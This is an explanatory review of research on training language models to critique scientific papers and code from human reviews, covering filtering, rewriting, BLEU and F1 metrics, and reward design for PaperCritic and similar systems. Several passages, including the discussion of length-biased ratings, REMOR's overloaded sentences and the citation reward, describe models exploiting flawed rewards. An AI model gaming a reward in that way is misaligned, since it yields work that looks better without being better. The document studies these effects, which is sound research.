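- A point is sound if everything it takes for granted is true, judging by the paper itself or by what researchers in the field know.
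- A point is substantive if it raises a moderate or significant concern that a main claim of the paper, or the central evidence for it, may not hold.

A reviewer makes an unsound point by saying that a paper has no control experiment when the appendix reports one. A complaint about a missing detail can be sound without being substantive.

The model labelled 27.1% of the points sound and substantive, and 27.9% only sound. The remaining 45.0% combines 25.9% that it labelled clearly unsound with 19.1% that it labelled uncertain, so it would be wrong to describe 45% of the criticisms as mistaken.

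These figures also mix human and machine writing. Ryu and colleagues report that the model wrote 72.8% of the sound and substantive points and people wrote 81.1% of the unsound ones. These shares give approximate figures for each group, assuming that "unsound" includes the uncertain points.

| Label | All points | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 27.1% | about 12% | about 52% |
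| Sound only | 27.9% | about 30% | about 25% |
| Not sound | 45.0% | about 58% | about 23% |

If "unsound" instead means only clearly unsound, about 34% of the human-written points are unsound. Under either definition, about 12% are sound and substantive, so a developer who wants a model to imitate only those would discard nearly nine in ten.

The human reviewers may not have been this much worse than the machine. The labelling model comes from the same family as the model that wrote the machine reviews, and may favour arguments that resemble its own. Ryu and colleagues also removed points that cite outside work, which may have included some of the reviewers' better-supported criticisms.

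### What agreement with experts allows one to conclude

To check the labels, Ryu and colleagues had three PhD students judge 226 points about seven papers. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares how two raters rank the same items and is 1 when the rankings match. The average correlation on whether a point was both sound and substantive was 0.597 between two students and 0.624 between a student and the labelling model.

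If each rater calls 27% of points sound and substantive, a correlation of 0.6 means that when one rater gives a point this label, another agrees about 71% of the time. That is far better than the 27% expected by chance, but the raters would still disagree about many points.

The result supports using the model in place of one more rater like these students. The difference of 0.027 on seven papers is too small to show that the model is better than they are. The labels could still be wrong, since people and models can make the same mistakes.

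The check is also weak evidence for the percentages in the table. A rater who is consistently harsher than another can still rank the points in much the same order, so a good correlation doesn't show how many points should be labelled unsound. And because the correlation pools human and machine writing, it could hide a bias towards one of them. Comparing the model's labels with the students' separately for each kind of writing would test for this.

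### What 45 scientists thought of human reviews

Kim and colleagues instead recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI models. They decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones, and then decided whether those that were at least marginally significant had enough evidence. Each scientist also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

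On average, 92.3% of the best reviewer's criticisms were correct, and 79.1% of the worst reviewer's. Human reviewing looks much better here than in PaperSound-23K. The scientists were told to mark a criticism incorrect if they had even slight doubt about it, so lenient marking doesn't explain the difference. But the studies differ in other ways. The journals went on to publish every paper in Kim and colleagues' study, while ICLR rejected about 60% of the papers in PaperSound-23K. Kim and colleagues also included criticisms about interest and clarity, and had specialists judge the criticisms instead of a model. Telling which difference matters most would require a study that changes one at a time.

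Many correct criticisms are still poor examples to imitate. Only 48.2% of the best reviewer's criticisms, and 36.2% of the worst reviewer's, were correct, clearly significant and well supported. GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, although the study limited it, but not people, to five criticisms per paper. A review written by a person is therefore not necessarily better than one a model could write.

Human reviews could also teach a model a field's norms, mostly through what reviewers don't ask for. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that the information stays inside CERN, the laboratory where the work took place, and that the field doesn't expect authors to release it. The scientists complained about the AI reviewers' ignorance of such norms more often than about anything else.

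That lesson is hard to extract, because reviewers of the same paper often notice different things. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review. If a reviewer doesn't mention an issue, the issue may be normal in the field, or the reviewer may have missed it. For the same reason, a developer who grades a model against a single human review will mark down many criticisms that another expert would have made.

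A second scientist also judged the reviews of 27 papers. On criticisms by human reviewers, the two scientists agreed about correctness 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which by its formula was about 83% here because both scientists marked nearly everything correct. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided data and was 0.81.

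The high raw agreement supports the claim that most of the human criticisms were correct. But the low kappa means the scientists rarely agreed on which ones were wrong, so a developer who deleted every criticism one expert marked incorrect would often be relying on that expert's opinion alone.

### People give longer reviews better ratings

Choosing training data by experts' ratings of whole reviews might take less work than inspecting comments by hand. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested how far such ratings can be trusted, using reviews from the NeurIPS 2022 conference. They took ten reviews, each of a different paper, and lengthened a copy of each without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

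In a randomized experiment, 458 experienced reviewers who had not reviewed the paper in question were assigned to rate either the original or a padded version of a review. Padded versions averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. When a random rating of each version of the same review is compared, the padded version wins 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Because the assignment was random and the useful content was the same, this is strong evidence that padding itself raised the ratings.

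Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 64% of comparisons corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.58. A reward model that learned from such ratings could therefore give a model higher scores for repeating itself. The study used only ten reviews, and the padding nearly tripled their length, so the effect of a few extra sentences may be much smaller. The raters were also volunteers, and they might have read more carefully if their ratings had affected a decision.

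Authors' ratings of reviews may also be biased towards favourable ones. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews in which one recommended accepting a paper and the other recommended rejecting it. The reviews in each pair had similar lengths and similar ratings from people who hadn't written the paper, but the paper's authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. Using authors' ratings as training labels would probably make a model too generous. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, so the favourable reviews may have been better in ways that the other raters missed.

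Even without these biases, individual ratings are noisy. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which review to rate higher about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. Averaging several people's ratings would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't remove a preference for length that most of them share.

### Whether unsuitable text does harm

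Inspection can show that a critique is hard to learn from, but not that training on it makes a model worse. A model that sees many comments may learn little from the unclear ones and much from the rest. Comments that ask questions may even teach it to ask when it is unsure, which is useful if it can read the answer. Removing half of a dataset also removes examples of unusual code and rare faults, and losing them could outweigh the benefit of cleaner text.

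The right choice also depends on how a developer uses the text. Unsound criticism is bad for a model to imitate, but if it is correctly labelled, it can help a reward model learn to recognise mistakes, as it did when Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic.

There are some signs of harm. Lu and colleagues gave several comment generators a piece of code in which two methods acquire the same two locks in opposite orders, so each can end up waiting forever for the other. One generator trained on mined review comments wrote only "Why is this needed". GPT-4, which had instructions and three examples but no further training on review comments, identified the fault and explained how to fix it.

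The vague question looks just like the comments that raters call unsuitable. But GPT-4 was a far more capable model, so the comparison doesn't show that those comments caused the failure. To find out, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on the original comments, a cleaned set, and a random subset of the originals the same size as the cleaned set. The random subset would separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of having less data.

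## Training experiments with code review comments

A developer with a large collection of review comments can train on it as is, filter it, rewrite it, or replace it with critiques from another source. Researchers have tried all four, mostly with versions of the same collection from GitHub. Most report their results in BLEU, a measure that is easy to misread.

### What BLEU measures

BLEU compares a generated comment with a reference, which in these experiments is the comment that the human reviewer wrote. The usual version is

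BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the generated comment that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for being shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so an exact copy scores 100.

Suppose a reviewer wrote "please return an error here instead of an empty list", and a model writes "please return an empty list here instead of an error". The model's advice is the opposite of the reviewer's, but it scores 50 because all ten words match, as do eight of the nine two-word sequences, four of the eight three-word sequences and one of the seven four-word sequences. Another model gives the reviewer's advice in different words, "this hides the failure, raise an exception", and scores zero because no two-word sequence matches.

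Some researchers count only exact matches, which is stricter still. Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) point out in *Code Review Automation* that this marks a comment wrong if it asks for the right change in different words, so they inspected 2,291 model outputs by hand.

BLEU is useful for comparing models scored against the same references, because the model with the higher score is better at predicting what reviewers wrote. But Milli and Dragan's counterexample showed that better prediction of someone's words can come with worse inference about what they meant.

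### Training on the comments as they are

In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues set a baseline by training CodeReviewer, a language model built for code review, on 141,259 comments, all weighted equally. They then examined its comments on 100 code changes. Forty-two were applicable, meaning that the code's author could have acted on them, and 20 made the same point as the human reviewer. Seven only expressed confusion about the code.

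Even for this baseline, Lin and colleagues removed comments by bots and the about 5% of original comments that contained only replacement code. They found that the code-only comments taught the model to copy chunks of the submitted code into its output, which raised its scores for matching text but made its comments worse.

### Filtering

*Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) tested whether training on unsuitable review comments does harm. For comparison, it included random training sets of the same size as the cleaned ones.

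They first labelled 270 training comments by hand and judged 98 of them (36%) to be noise, meaning that the comment was unclear or asked for no change. Tufano and colleagues had found about 25% of examples to be problematic across three collections. Liu and colleagues used that group's published data to calculate a rate of 32% for the shared collection alone. Centellas-Claros and colleagues credit 38% to Tufano's group and 25% to Liu's, but they seem to have swapped the two. The 25% is Tufano's, and 38% matches the 274 noisy comments among the 726 test comments that Liu's group assembled from both groups' labels.

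Liu and colleagues then used two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, to sort the whole training set. On the hand-labelled sample, GPT-3.5 accepted only 37% of the suitable comments, and 85% of the comments it accepted were suitable. Llama 3 accepted 85% of the suitable comments, and 75% of the comments it accepted were suitable. The table gives the BLEU scores of CodeReviewer after training on each set. The last two columns cover the 726 labelled test comments.

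| Training set | Comments | All tests | Suitable tests | Noisy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 5.41 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 5.18 |
| Random, same size | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 | 5.66 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 5.02 |
| Random, same size | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | 5.43 |

Every model in the table was scored against the same references, so the comparison is fair. Discarding two-thirds of the comments at random made almost no difference, while discarding the ones that GPT-3.5 rejected raised the score on suitable comments by 13%. This is good evidence that the choice of comments matters and that training on the unsuitable ones did some harm. A second model, CodeT5, improved by a similar amount.

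The effect is small in absolute terms. When Liu and colleagues halved the batch size, a routine training setting, BLEU rose from 5.3 to 5.7, a larger gain than filtering produced on the full test set. An average score also can't show whether the model lost its ability to recognise rare faults because the training set was smaller.

Their hand ratings of 100 code changes look more impressive. With the stricter filter, the average score for information rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and relevance rose from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. But the information scale gives low marks to comments that only ask for clarification, and the filter had removed such comments from the training data, so a model would score higher just by no longer asking questions. The raters also didn't judge whether the comments were correct, because that often requires context beyond the code change. The model trained on filtered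 data therefore wrote more specific comments, but the ratings can't show that it was right more often.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models*, filtered by what happened after the comment. Their method asks whether the comment makes the author's next version of the code easier to predict. It uses perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable:

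PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(xᵢ | earlier text)),

where x₁ to x_N are the successive pieces of the text. The score of a comment is

DS = PPL(revised code | original code) − PPL(revised code | original code and comment).

A positive score means that the comment helped. Yu and colleagues took the median score from four models and kept 64,934 of 150,406 training comments (43%). On 600 comments labelled by hand, the method was right 87% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

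They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on either the full set or the filtered one. In a further step, they used the rejected comments as examples of what not to write. BLEU rose from 8.33 with the full set to 11.87 with the filtered set, and to 13.13 with the further step. Two graduate students also compared the model's comments with the human ones for 300 changes. The number of model comments that pointed to the right place in the code rose from 211 to 240, which is probably a real improvement. The number that described the same issue or solution as the human comment rose only from 50 to 56, which could easily be chance. With Llama 3.1, BLEU nearly doubled and the number of matching descriptions rose from 38 to 50.

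BLEU may have risen so much more than the human ratings because the test set contained only comments that the same filter had accepted. The filter also probably favours comments that include replacement code, because they make the revision easy to predict. Yu and colleagues started from the same 150,406 comments as Lin and colleagues but did not remove the code-only ones, and in one of their published examples the trained model's comment is just a block of code. Their experiment also lacks a random set of the same size for comparison, so it is weaker evidence for filtering than Liu's.

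The filter would reject good advice that the code's author ignored. In one published example, a reviewer recommends a check that also covers missing values. The author didn't adopt the check, so the comment counts as undesired.

### Giving experienced reviewers more weight

Instead of discarding comments, Lin and colleagues let some of them influence the model more than others. They measured a reviewer's experience by s, the share of a project's earlier code changes that the person had written, or the share of its pull requests that the person had reviewed. They then multiplied the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, by a weight:

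loss = e^(1 + s) · Σ −ln P(next piece of the comment | code change and comment so far).

A comment by someone who wrote half of the earlier changes counts e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much as one by a newcomer.

They had some reason to expect this to help. When they compared 88 comments by very experienced reviewers with 88 by people with no recorded history in the project, the experienced reviewers explained their reasoning more often, by 34 percentage points. They also wrote more about faults in how the code works and less about names and layout.

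Lin and colleagues trained twelve versions that differed in how they combined writing and reviewing experience and in whether that experience was measured across the whole project or only part of it. BLEU rose from 7.27 to at most 7.60. The number of applicable comments per 100 rose from 42 to 54 in the best version and averaged about 48 across all twelve. Between 17 and 23 per 100 made the same point as the human reviewer, compared with 20 for the baseline.

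The best result is only just statistically significant, and with twelve versions tested, one result like it could easily be luck. Eleven of the twelve beat the baseline, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all of them were compared with the same baseline model on the same 100 changes. The change in style is more convincing. Every version gave reasons more often than the baseline did. The baseline gave reasons in 8 comments out of 100, the best version in 18, and the human reviewers in 68.

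Experience is also an indirect measure of quality. One person can more easily do a large share of the work in a project with few contributors, so the weighting favours comments from such projects as well as comments from experts.

### Rewriting

A developer can also reword a comment while keeping its point. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to rate 176,613 comments, and discarded the 5,895 rated least relevant, including "Same here etc :)". The model then rewrote the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite, using the code change as context. They called the resulting dataset CuRev.

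To test the effect of rewriting code review comments, researchers took 20,000 comments in both their original and rewritten forms and trained a separate copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on three-quarters of each set. The copy trained on rewritten comments had a BLEU score of 11.26, 46% higher than the 7.71 of the copy trained on the originals.

However, each copy was tested on the remaining quarter of its own set. One had to predict comments written by people and the other comments written by Llama, which is likely to be easier because Llama's style is much more uniform. In the full CuRev collection, 74% of the comments begin with "consider", so a model that learned only this habit would match the first word of most references. The 46% therefore doesn't show that reviewing improved. A fairer test would score both copies against the same references, or have programmers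 rate their comments without knowing which copy wrote them.

The other reported gain, 22%, is in CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU for program code that also compares the code's structure. DeepSeek-Coder revised code by following either the original comments or the rewritten ones, and its score rose from 0.36 to 0.44 with the rewritten ones. Both sets of revisions had the same target, which makes this the better comparison. But the model was not trained further on either set of comments. In their introduction, Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the gain to fine-tuning, but they describe only prompting in their account of the experiment. The result is evidence that rewritten comments are easier for a model to follow. Some of the gain may also have come from Llama's own analysis of the code when it rewrote the comments, since Llama is about ten times the size of DeepSeek-Coder.

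Rewriting can change what the reviewer meant. One reviewer asked, with some swearing, whether −1 or 0 should mark an invalid result. Llama turned this into a recommendation to return 0 for consistency with standard conventions, a reason the reviewer never gave. Across the collection, Llama classed 63% of comments as telling the author what to do before rewriting and 90% after. Some of the new instructions must have begun as questions or observations. A rewriter also can't restore context it has never seen, such as the agreement behind "same problem here".

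The average clarity score, which Llama also assigned, rose from 6.89 to 8.96 according to the paper. That overstates the gain, because the paper's breakdown by category implies that clarity started at 7.71 and that 6.89 was the average for conciseness.

*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026), a follow-up accepted by a journal in July 2026, tries to preserve more of the human writing. The new pipeline leaves 92,894 comments unchanged because Llama rated them civil, clear and concise. It rewrites the other 77,824, each time showing Llama ten randomly chosen good comments as examples of style. Only 6% of the resulting comments begin with "consider".

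BLEU was 11.05, almost as high as for CuRev. Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated "consider" may have inflated the earlier score. The new result suggests that this word wasn't the main cause. But they again tested each model on its own kind of comment, so other regularities in Llama's writing could still explain much of the gain. CodeBLEU rose further, to 0.49, again without training. Leaving good comments alone may be better than rewriting every comment, although the rewritten comments also differed from the earlier ones.

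Llama's ratings of comments also differ from those of the groups that filter. The new pipeline kept "Why was this change made?" as a high-quality comment, but Liu and colleagues labelled a very similar question, "Why do we have this flag?", as noise.

### Replacing

Two recent systems do not use reviewers' comments as training targets. Sphinx, from January 2026, compares a draft change with the code that the project finally merged and generates a comment from the difference. Each comment is therefore about an actual change, and the system has the evidence for it as input. The comments still reflect people's decisions about what to merge, but not their reasons. In the invented example of the configuration loader, a generated comment might ask for the new error and the renamed variable as if they mattered equally.

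*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced CTRL, a method that doesn't need a reference comment. A critic model reads a faulty program and writes a critique. A second model, which stays fixed during training, revises the program, and the critic earns a reward if the revision passes tests. With repeated rounds of critique and revision, CTRL improved pass rates on difficult programming problems by up to 106% in relative terms.

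This largely removes the mismatch between the intended reader and the model, because the critic learns to write for the language model that will use its advice. But a critique that gets a model to produce passing code could be tedious or baffling to a programmer, and the reward doesn't penalize this.

### Project knowledge or passing tests

Some researchers think human comments are worth cleaning because they contain knowledge that tests miss, such as a team's conventions or which parts of a program will soon change. The shared collection supports this view. Llama classified 80% of the collection's comments as suggestions for refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does, and only 19% as bug fixes. Code normally passes the same tests before and after refactoring, so a critic rewarded only for passing tests would learn nothing from most of the issues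 these reviewers raised.

Lin and colleagues add that companies have reported high adoption of review models trained on their own private comments. They suggest that experienced engineers and strict review habits made those comments better training examples. This is encouraging, but the tools may have succeeded for other reasons.

The argument for training on a checkable outcome is that a test gives the same result no matter who runs it, while trained readers disagree about which comments are worth keeping. Refactoring may also matter less than its share of the comments suggests. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which open-source developers rated comments about functional defects and missing checks as the most useful, and comments about visual layout as the least. A critic trained on tests could therefore catch much of what developers value even if it missed most of what reviewers say.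 This argument works best for self-contained programs with thorough tests. If the tests are not thorough, a critic can be rewarded for advice that leaves a serious fault in place.

Yu and colleagues combine the two approaches by using the code author's revisions to choose which human comments to keep. Their model got better at finding the right place in the code, which is modest evidence that outcomes can help sort human criticism. But none of these experiments settles the dispute, because that would require training the same model once on cleaned human comments and once on test results, then having programmers use both versions.

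Resemblance to human comments can't show whether a critic's comments are good, because a critic trained on tests has no reason to phrase things as reviewers do. Tufano and colleagues found that ChatGPT was competitive at revising code in response to a comment but struggled to comment as a human reviewer would. Its comments may have been poor, or only different. In the baseline results from Lin and colleagues, only 20 of the 42 comments that an author could have acted on made the human reviewer's point, so a test that rewarded agreement with the reviewer would have counted the other 22 as failures.

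## Training experiments with peer reviews and transfer to other kinds of criticism

Most peer reviews include a rating, so researchers can compare ratings as well as wording. If the reviewers gave a paper 3 out of 10 and a model gives it 8, they disagree, however they phrased their reviews. But a model can give the right rating without noticing what is wrong with the paper.

### Imitating reviewers

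For *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write reviews of machine-learning papers. They collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, starting in 2022. They removed unusually short and long reviews and kept only those whose writers had said they were fairly confident, which left about 79,000. They used the earliest version of each paper they could download. Authors often fix what reviewers complain about, so a model trained on the final versions would learn to criticise faults the papers no longer have.

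Idahl and Ahmadi describe selecting reviews only by length and confidence, but Wu and colleagues attribute the model's performance to a selection of reviews with varied kinds of criticism. Idahl and Ahmadi didn't train a second model on the unfiltered reviews, so their results can't show whether the selection helped.

The trained model was tested on 400 papers from later conferences. Its rating matched at least one human reviewer's for 55.5% of the papers, compared with 14.0% for the same model before training and 23.8% for GPT-4o. The untrained model and the other general-purpose models rated the papers far too high, with averages between 6.9 and 8.1 out of 10. Training the model to imitate human reviews corrected this, bringing its average down to 5.4, the same as the human reviewers'.

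The training may not have taught the model to tell good papers from bad ones. The model's rating was on average 0.96 points away from the reviewers' average for the paper. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, giving every paper the average rating of 5.4 would also produce an average error of about 0.96 (0.8 × 1.2). That error would be even smaller if the 1.2 refers to individual ratings and not to each paper's average. The exact matches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because reviewers often disagree and the model needed to match only one of them.

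Idahl and Ahmadi also had GPT-4o judge which of two generated reviews was closer to the human ones. It chose the trained model's review over GPT-4o's own for 60% of the papers. But it was told to compare the ratings as well as the text, so the trained model could have won some comparisons only because its ratings were more realistic. No human judged the reviews, and Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that a review can resemble a human one without being good.

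Planted errors provide a more direct test of whether a reviewer can find faults. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 papers from an earlier dataset by Dycke and Gurevych, who had added one logical error to each. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 in several ways on reviews of ICLR papers. Two versions that learned by imitating example reviews mentioned the planted error in 2% and 5% of the papers. A version that also received rewards for technical depth and for referring to the paper's content found the error in 17%. ProReviewer, which received similar rewards and kept a log of the claims it had checked, found it in 27%.

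The two imitators' ratings were about 1.4 points from the reviewers' average, closer than those of a model fifty times larger that was given instructions but not trained on reviews. Yet the larger model found between 15% and 21% of the planted errors. A model can therefore learn to rate papers like a reviewer without learning to find faults like one. Fang and colleagues don't report how the small model did on this test before training, so imitation may not have made it worse at finding errors, but it doesn't seem to have made it good at finding them.

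### Rewards for topics, citations and resemblance

Reinforcement learning requires a developer to decide what makes one review better than another and express that as a number. Several of the systems below use GRPO, a method in which the model writes several reviews of the same paper and training moves it towards the ones that score above the group's average. These systems differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

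In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) use a classifier to check each sentence of a review for eight things, including criticism, praise, examples, suggestions and discussion of methods. The review's score is the sum of the shares of sentences that contain each one, plus a measure of how many words the review has in common with the paper it reviews. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the highest-scoring tenth of their ICLR reviews, about 1,700 reviews, and then trained it with the score as its reward.

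On this measure, human reviews averaged 1.654 and the trained model averaged 3.884. Word overlap contributes almost nothing to either figure, so the average human sentence contained about 1.6 of the eight things and the average model sentence about 3.8. The model seems to have learned to do more in each sentence, for example by praising the results, calling them important and suggesting a clearer table all at once. The classifier can't tell whether a criticism is true, so the scores don't show that the model's reviews were better. Taechoyotin and Acuna say their findings need confirmation from experts who don't know who wrote each review.

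Taechoyotin and Acuna also trained a version with weights fitted to predict people's votes for the better of two reviews, using 130 comparisons. Word overlap with the paper received 96% of the total weight, and criticism received the minimum they allowed. Overlap needs a large weight partly because its values are small, but it still accounts for about four-fifths of the average human review's score under these weights. They found the resulting model's reviews long, redundant and hard to follow, and preferred the version with equal weights. The sample of votes was small, but the result resembles Goldberg and colleagues' finding that padding raised people's ratings of reviews. People can vote for features that make a review worse when a model exaggerates them.

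Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, assume that a good reviewer gives high ratings to papers that other researchers will later cite. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,861 peer reviews and then trained it with the reward

R = 10 − 1.8 · |r − ĉ| + b, where ĉ = min(10, c/5).

Here r is the model's rating and c is the number of citations. The bonus b is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. A paper with 20 citations has a target ĉ of 4, so a rating of 4 earns 10 points and a rating of 7 earns 4.6. The formula doesn't include the text of the review, so two reviews with the same rating earn the same reward, even if one describes a flaw that the paper doesn't have.

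The main test used the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue had later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 after fine-tuning alone and 0.492 for the human ratings. The correlation was 0.612 for all 2,365 such papers and 0.461 for the papers on which Rasool and colleagues tuned the training settings, so 0.776 is probably too optimistic. Of the rejected papers that later had the greatest impact, the model rated 10.2% at 7 or higher, while human reviewers rated 1.8% that high. But the model's ratings of the 1,000 papers were on average about one point higher than the humans' ratings, so more papers would pass that threshold even if the model were no better at identifying high-impact work.

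When Rasool and colleagues compared the model with other systems, they gave it only each paper's title and abstract. A model can use these to predict whether a topic will attract interest, but not to check whether the experiments support the claims. Some of the famous papers may also have been in its original training data. Predicting citations could help an editor, but it has little to do with criticism. Rasool and colleagues didn't systematically evaluate the written reviews.

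Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, use human reviews as the standard but reward similar meaning rather than similar wording. They also check each citation in a generated review against the logged results of the model's literature search. They don't fine-tune on human reviews, partly because they think this copies reviewers' style, biases and noise, and partly because the reviews don't record the searches the model has to learn to make. They also leave out the ratings, because published ratings usually date from after the discussion and may no longer fit the initial review.

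The citation check is a sensible way to discourage invented references. But a valid criticism that no reviewer made would still receive a low similarity reward.

### Precision, recall and F1

Ryu and colleagues give a model credit for good points whether or not the reference contains them. Their reference for each paper is its set of vetted points, the ones in PaperSound-23K that the labelling model marked as both sound and substantive. They score a generated review with two quantities:

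- Precision is the share of the model's points that are sound and substantive.
- Recall is the share of the vetted reference points for that paper that the model also raised.

Suppose the reference contains four vetted points. A model writes five points, of which three are sound and substantive, and two of those three match points in the reference. Its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The third good point counts toward precision even though it isn't in the reference.

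F1 combines the two quantities:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 for this review is 0.55. A more cautious model might write a single good point that matches one of the four. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. The cautious review would score higher on an ordinary average of precision and recall, at 0.63 against 0.55, but it scores lower on F1 because F1 stays low when either quantity is low.

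### Training PaperCritic

Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic in two stages, starting from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In the first stage, they fine-tuned it to reproduce up to nine vetted points for each of the 889 training papers. They ordered the points so that consecutive ones concerned different claims where possible, to encourage the model to cover the whole paper.

In the second stage, the model wrote six reviews of each paper, and the reward for each review was its F1. Smaller models graded the reviews because using a leading model to grade every point would have been expensive. Another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained to copy GPT-5.4's judgements, assessed soundness. A 35-billion-parameter model assessed whether each point was substantive and whether it matched the reference. A matching point had to make essentially the same criticism and be at least as specific.

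The table shows the results on 100 other ICLR papers. Each figure is an average over papers, so the F1 in a row doesn't follow exactly from the precision and recall beside it.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Both stages, full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Both stages, precision counts only matches | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
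| Both stages, no reward for recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Both stages, no check for soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |

Ryu and colleagues also trained models of the same size by more conventional methods, such as rewarding reviews that resembled a reference review or that a judge preferred to a human one. The best of these models reached an F1 of 23.7.

The match-only result is the most informative for anyone who wants to use found critiques as an answer key. That model raised nearly as many of the reference points as PaperCritic, but less than half as many of its points were sound and substantive. When only matches count, a true point that is missing from the reference gets no more reward than a false one, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish between them. In the next two rows, the model became too cautious without a reward for recall and made many unfounded criticisms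 without the soundness check.

PaperCritic also had a higher F1 than the much larger models Claude Opus 5 (39.1) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (39.3). Claude raised 73.8% of the reference points, far more than PaperCritic, but scored lower because only 29.3% of its own points passed both tests. An author who wants to hear every serious objection, and doesn't mind dismissing the bad ones, might prefer Claude's review. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 12.6 points. That interval accounts only for the choice of test papers. Ryu and colleagues trained the model once, and another training run might have come out differently. Training also raised the F1 of an 8-billion-parameter version from 4.2 to 34.9, which was still below the smaller version's score.

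### Transfer to journals, code, contracts and stories

Ryu and colleagues then tested the 4-billion-parameter model on four kinds of text it had not seen in either stage of training. The scores in the first three rows are F1, and the score for stories is recall.

| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from *Nature* and its sister journals | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
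| Code review | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Feedback on stories | 78 | 74 | 90 |

Fine-tuning on points about ICLR papers helped a little with papers from other sciences but lowered the scores on the other three tasks. The drop for stories was four stories out of 100 and could easily be chance. The drop for code was much more serious, with the share of human comments that the model also raised falling from 8.9% to 1.0%. Reinforcement learning, still with only ICLR papers, more than reversed all three losses.

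The tests measure different things. For the journal papers, GPT-5.4 decided whether each point was correct, significant and well supported. For code, a generated comment counted as right only if it matched one of 598 comments by human reviewers. The contracts contained 298 planted conflicts with the law, and the model also received the relevant legal text. The story test scored feedback only on whether it mentioned the biggest problem in a deliberately damaged story, so irrelevant advice did not lower the score.

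Precision rose from the base model's 34.0 to 76.3 on the journal papers, where GPT-5.4 judged each point on its merits, but only from 7.7 to 8.3 on code and from 13.7 to 14.7 on contracts. Recall rose on all three, most of all on contracts, from 15.0 to 37.3. The model therefore found more of the known faults in unfamiliar material, but its precision rose substantially only where the grader applied a standard much like the one used in training.

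Some of PaperCritic's gain in recall may come from writing more. On the ICLR test papers, its reviews were more than twice as long as the fine-tuned model's and about 1.5 times as long as the base model's. The other tests allowed up to eight points of any length, and a long point can cover several faults. Still, padding alone probably wouldn't have more than doubled recall on the contracts, especially without lowering precision.

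The scores for code remain low. Even after reinforcement learning, the model raised only 17% of the human reviewers' comments. The scores are low partly because a correct comment that no human made counts as an error. The model also saw only the change and its description, so it could hardly have reproduced comments that depend on the rest of the program or on an earlier discussion. The result shows that training on paper reviews can improve a model's code reviews somewhat, but it doesn't make the model a good code reviewer.

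### Why fine-tuning may have hurt

After fine-tuning, the model probably still knew how to review code but used that knowledge less well, which would explain the loss. The second stage contained no code, and it's hard to see how ICLR papers could have retaught the model about programming errors it had forgotten. After three passes through lists of objections to machine-learning papers, it may have written fewer points about code, or points of the wrong kind, such as requests for another baseline. Its output may also have been harder to split into separate points, which the scoring requires.

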